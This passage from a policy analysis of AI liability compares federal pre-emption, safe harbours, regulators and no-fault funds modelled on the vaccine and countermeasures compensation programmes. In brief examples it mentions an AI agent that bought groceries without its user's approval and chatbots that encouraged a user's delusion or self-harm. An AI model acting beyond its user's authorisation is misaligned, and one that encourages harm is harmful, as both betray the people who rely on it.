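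How much protection the bargain would give developers depends on who could enforce the duty and whether "laws" includes tort law. In the earlier example, a company tested its model for biological misuse only in English, and a man who wrote in Portuguese made 150 people ill. In most states, those people could sue the company for negligence today. If the override covered their claims and only the government could enforce the federal duty, they could no longer sue, even though the same law would declare that the company owed a duty of care.

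The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Democrats then won both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

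### Making the override conditional

Congress could override state liability and still let injured people sue. An unenacted proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn combines pre-emption with liability for developers and deployers and a federal right to sue. Its liability sections are headed "harm to business or consumer", so whether a bystander like the neighbour was covered would depend on how the proposal defines those words.

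Pre-emption could also work as a safe harbour. The proposals above would lift state obligations for every developer the act covers, including one that ignores its federal duties and pays the fine. A drafter could instead lift them only for a developer that holds a current federal assessment. A developer that failed its assessment or let it expire would again be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, on top of any federal fine. Developers would then have a reason to keep their assessments current even if the fine was small. For this to work, the states would need to keep their laws and enforcement staff, which they might be reluctant to pay for if most large developers complied.

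## Paying people who are harmed and bringing out the facts

If a legislature blocked the neighbour's claim, she would lose the chance to win damages and a public finding that the developer was careless. Before the trial, her lawyers could have obtained the company's test results and questioned its engineers under oath. An appeal court might also have clarified what reasonable care requires of all other developers. A legislature that takes away a lawsuit therefore has to decide how to pay the person harmed and which of the lawsuit's other benefits to replace.

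### What can replace a lawsuit

Lawsuits don't reliably produce findings or documents. The parties settled *Garcia* before trial, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careless. Judges often let companies keep documents confidential, and a company can raise its settlement offer just before damaging ones come out. One jury's verdict doesn't bind the next, so the meaning of reasonable care develops slowly, mostly through appeals. But an injured person can start a lawsuit without an official's permission and choose which questions to ask.

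| What a lawsuit can provide | Regulator | Incident investigation | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public finding of fault | Partly: it can find that a developer broke a rule | Usually finds causes, not legal fault | No |
| Access to company documents | Yes, but the public may not see them | Yes, if investigators can demand them | Only what the statute lists |
| A definition of reasonable care | Yes, by writing rules | Can recommend precautions | Shows what companies do, not what they should do |

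Regulators are the best substitute for courts in defining care, because they can write a rule for every developer before anyone is hurt. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) argued that state liability law would respond better to new harms because it keeps adjusting the standard of care. That argument is a good one when nobody predicted the harm, since a court has to decide whatever case arrives. When the danger is already known, a regulator's rule is better, because it can take several years for an appeal to settle which tests a developer should have run.

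A regulator can also demand documents, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but the neighbour might never see them. Information that developers must disclose by law reaches the public more easily, but it would rarely include the messages in which managers put off a fix.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is a useful model for incident investigations. It publishes a detailed account of the cause and recommends changes. It doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of trials for damages. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, suggest a similar approach for a mental health chatbot, in which an independent safety board would analyse the root cause of each critical incident. Engineers on such a board could probably explain better than a jury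 why a model had encouraged a delusion.

None of these substitutes gives the neighbour a ruling that the company wronged her. A fine comes closest, but the state could impose one without mentioning her.

A legislature that mainly wants to limit payouts can keep that ruling by capping damages and letting the suit go ahead. But if the cap is too low, lawyers may not take the case. American injury lawyers usually take about a third of the award and nothing if they lose. Under a $300,000 cap, the neighbour's lawyer would earn about $100,000, which might not cover the experts needed to explain a language model to a jury. Making a losing developer pay the neighbour's legal costs on top of the cap would solve this.

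### How the vaccine programme pays

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is the main American example of a fund that replaces most lawsuits against an industry. Congress created the program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages.

Manufacturers pay for the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. The fund held $4.7 billion at the end of November 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Because the tax is flat, it gives a manufacturer no reason to improve its product, so drug regulators have to provide that incentive.

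The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that an injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. Government medical staff review the records, Justice Department lawyers respond, and one of eight court officers called special masters decides the case. The injury must have lasted more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. The usual deadline is three years from the first symptom.

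The petitioner must show that the vaccine caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. If her injury and its timing match the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If they don't, she needs a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

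The health secretary can change the table after consulting an advisory commission and the public, which leaves it open to political influence. Officials added shoulder injuries from injections in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and later withdrew that rule.

The programme covers medical care and lost earnings without an overall limit. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, $250,000 for a death, and no punitive damages. Congress set both limits in 1986 and has not raised them, so inflation has removed about two-thirds of their value. The fund also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for a losing petition if the petitioner had a reasonable basis for it and acted in good faith. Lawyers can't charge their clients anything more.

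People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run the programme. Almost exactly half of the 26,670 decided petitions led to compensation, and the programme had paid out about $5.6 billion. The success rate is now much higher, at 85% (1,452 of 1,713 petitions) for those decided between June 2024 and November 2025, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025). The lifetime figure includes more than 4,300 dismissals in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, after special masters had rejected test cases claiming that vaccines caused autism.

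HRSA says about one person is compensated for every million vaccine doses distributed, although its figures for 2006 to 2024 give a rate of nearly two per million.

The programme is slower and more adversarial than its design suggests. A special master is supposed to decide within 240 days, but a decision typically takes two to three years. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fund paid about $143 million to petitioners and about $64 million in lawyers' fees and costs. The two sides do not have to argue about fault, but they still have to settle causation and the size of the award.

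An injured person keeps a limited right to sue. She must go through the programme first if she wants more than $1,000. She can then sue the manufacturer if she rejects the programme's judgment, or if she withdraws after the special master misses the deadline. The 1986 Act bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that this rules out every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. She can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning to doctors.

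As a substitute for lawsuits, the programme does far better at compensating people than at establishing fault. The manufacturer isn't a party, so the petitioner's lawyers can't search its files as they could in a lawsuit against it. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The 1986 Act partly made up for this by creating a national system for reporting adverse events, and scientific panels have since reviewed the evidence on causes several times.

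### A much weaker bargain

Congress strengthened manufacturers' protection in the PREP Act of 2005 but gave injured people a weaker fund. When the health secretary declares an emergency, the Act shields from liability those who make, distribute or administer "covered countermeasures", such as vaccines, drugs and masks. The declaration for COVID-19 vaccines runs until the end of 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) compares the fund with the older one.

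| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Money voted by Congress |
| Usual deadline | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof of cause for an unlisted injury | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
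| Lost earnings | No fixed yearly limit | Up to $50,000 a year |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid by the fund | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Right to sue the manufacturer | Limited, after using the programme | Only for wilful misconduct |

By 1 June 2026 the countermeasures programme had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It found 149 eligible, fewer than 2% of those decided, and had paid 90. Most rejections were for missing medical records (3,081) or a missed deadline (2,673), not because officials judged the injury unrelated to the product. Even among claims decided on the medical evidence, only about 8% succeeded.

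The payments are small too. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* found that by June 2024 the programme had paid about $419,000 to 14 people hurt by COVID-19 countermeasures. One of them received $370,376, so the other 13 shared less than $50,000. The programme generally pays only what insurance and other sources don't cover. A list from HRSA (2025) includes a payment of $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, after a swine flu vaccine.

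Part of the trouble was that the programme was unprepared, with four staff when the pandemic began. Decisions that needed a medical review took two years on average. Of the 392 internal appeals that panels had reviewed by July 2024, they sent only three back for another look.

The other difficulty was that the products were new, so there was little research on the injuries they could cause. The health secretary had issued no injury table for them by April 2025. A demanding standard of proof is hardest to meet in a product's first years, before the studies have been done, and an AI fund would start in the same position.

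### A no-fault fund for AI harm

Proposals for AI funds are much less detailed than either programme, and the two described here are policy proposals rather than bills. Haykel suggests setting compensation schedules for different kinds of harm, such as unauthorised purchases and business disruption, and testing schemes in narrow fields before introducing a general one. Liu and Liu would give the operator of a health chatbot a limited safe harbour only if independent checks confirmed its safety measures and injured users could claim from insurance or a no-fault scheme.

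Developers are the obvious source of money for a compensation fund, but if membership is voluntary, careful developers could leave. Suppose a fund has two members of equal size, a careful one whose model causes $10 million of claims a year and a careless one whose model causes $50 million. If each pays $30 million, the careful developer can save $20 million by leaving and paying its own claims. The fund then has to charge the careless one $50 million. Haykel identifies this problem, which insurers call adverse selection. Compulsory membership prevents it. Charging each developer according to its past claims would also give both a reason to be careful, at least for harms common enough to produce a reliable record.

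Developers that give their models away are harder to charge for a compensation fund. The vaccine fund covers only injuries from taxed vaccines. An AI fund with the same rule would exclude people hurt by a free model whose developer paid nothing, and when they filed a claim, many of them wouldn't know which model had hurt them. Covering everyone would be fairer to victims, but developers that pay into the fund would bear the cost of harm from other companies' models.

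The largest obstacle is proving what caused the harm. Haykel writes that a fund would need only to verify that harm occurred and falls within a covered category. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without the permission of the reporter using it. Haykel's test works for that loss because the agent's records show what it bought and whether the user approved, but it doesn't work for most injuries, as the lawyers' bills in the vaccine programme suggest.

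A vaccine-style table that presumes causation from timing would fail for self-harm. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million weekly users in the United States with the same suicide rate, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot caused none of the deaths. Most would have used it in the week before they died. Paying $250,000 for each death would cost $3.5 billion a year, about 17 times what the vaccine fund paid out in 2025.

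An AI table would have to list kinds of model behavior. For example, it might presume causation if a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he did so within a month. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that an official would decide instead of a jury. The fund would need the power to demand conversation logs, because nobody could apply the table without them.

The neighbour's claim would raise more drafting problems. The logs belong to her attacker's account, so the fund would have to obtain them for her. The statute would also have to say whether his decision to attack her broke the chain of causation. If the legislature copied the countermeasures programme's deadline, her one-year filing period might start with his last conversation with the chatbot, before she knew that one was involved. She would also receive no compensation for pain.

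A fund like this suits frequent, modest harms better than catastrophes. The vaccine fund's $4.7 billion would cover less than half of the $10 billion accident in the running example. Losses of that size need the layers of cover described earlier for nuclear plants.

The oil spill fund is one way to pay people quickly and still hold companies accountable. It compensates victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund could pay the neighbour's hospital bills and then sue the developer, and she could still sue for the rest of her losses. The fund's lawyers would see many claims at once and could notice a pattern that no single victim would. But they might be too cautious or too friendly with the industry to sue, so the statute should let victims bring the case if the fund declines.

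### What the Supreme Court accepted in 1978

A fund or cap that leaves victims with less than a court would have awarded raises a constitutional question. The leading case is *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near planned nuclear plants, environmental groups and others challenged the original $560 million cap in the Price-Anderson Act. A federal trial court ruled in 1977 that the cap was unconstitutional, partly because it didn't ensure adequate compensation, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

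The Court treated the cap as an ordinary economic law, which needs only a rational purpose, and encouraging private companies to build reactors was enough. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give victims anything in exchange for their common-law claims, because it thought the Act provided "a reasonably just substitute". Victims had an assured fund, and companies gave up important legal defences after a serious accident. Congress had also promised to take whatever action it thought necessary if the damage exceeded the cap.

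The trial court had worried that the cap would encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court replied that the government still examined every plant before licensing it and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest damages in an accident.

A federal cap on AI liability would probably survive a similar challenge, because promoting a valuable industry is a rational purpose. It would be more likely to survive if it came with compulsory insurance or a fund and made claims easier to prove. Complete immunity in return for published documents gives victims no substitute, so it would raise the question the Court left open.

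The Court's answer about carelessness applies less well to AI, because developers don't need a federal licence to release a model, and a model that causes a disaster doesn't destroy itself as a reactor might. These differences matter more to whether a cap is wise than to whether it is likely to be held lawful, since courts rarely strike down an economic law for being unwise.

*Duke Power* also doesn't protect a state cap from challenges under the state's own constitution. The supreme courts of Illinois, Georgia and Florida have struck down malpractice caps under their state constitutions, including three of the five caps that Zabinski and Black studied. A state legislature that wants to cap AI liability therefore needs to check the state's case law first.

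### Contracts that make customers pay

A developer can shift its liability without a statute by asking its business customers to agree to reimburse it. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on a developer's model and signs such an agreement. A stranger hurt by one of the app's users sues the developer and wins $2 million. The agreement doesn't bind her, so the developer has to pay her, but it can then demand the $2 million from the start-up.

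Arnold warned senators that powerful developers could use these clauses to push liability onto smaller companies that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. If the start-up has only $200,000, the clause may bankrupt it, but the developer still bears $1.8 million and has almost as much reason to be careful as before. The clauses weaken the developer's incentive most when its customers are rich. In the running example, if customers could reimburse $7 billion of a $10 billion accident, the developer would have only $3 billion at stake and would buy neither safety measure.

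Customers who could judge a model's risk might correct this by demanding a lower price, but only if they could go to another developer. A hospital may be able to bargain this way, but a three-person start-up probably has to accept the standard terms.

Arnold would have Congress limit clauses that shift a developer's liability to others, while allowing developers to promise to cover their users. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes has a similar rule. There is a precedent in construction, where most states restrict contracts that make a subcontractor pay for someone else's negligence.

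A general ban would go too far, because a customer that strips out a model's safeguards ought to pay for the resulting harm. A narrower rule would stop a developer from passing on liability for its own share of the blame when third parties are injured. It should also bar clauses in which the customer gives up its right to make the developer contribute. Otherwise, a hospital that had to pay the whole award under joint and several liability could not recover the developer's share.
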